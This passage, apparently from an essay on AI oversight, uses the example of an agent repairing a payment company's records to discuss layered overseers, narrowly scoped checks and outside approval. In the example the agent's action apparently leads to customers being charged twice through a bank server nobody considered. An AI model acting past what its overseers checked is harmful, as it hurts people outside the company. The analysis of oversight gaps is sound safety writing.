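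The company can make the regress less troublesome by giving each overseer a smaller job than that of whoever it oversees. The agent has to serve everything the company wants from the repair. The manager only has to decide which deletions to allow, and a clerk who checks on her only has to compare the records with last night's copy. The company can specify the clerk's job almost completely, which leaves little for a further overseer to check. But the smaller jobs cover only the dangers the company has thought of, and nobody there has thought to ask about the server.

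LaCroix asks *whom* a system is aligned for, which suggests looking outside the payment company. The engineer, the manager and the clerk all work there and draw on what the company knows. The customers who pay twice don't work there, and they will notice the second charge when it appears on their statements. The bank's staff know which of their servers is live, so they could prevent the second charge if the company needed the bank's agreement before an agent could send anything to the bank's systems.
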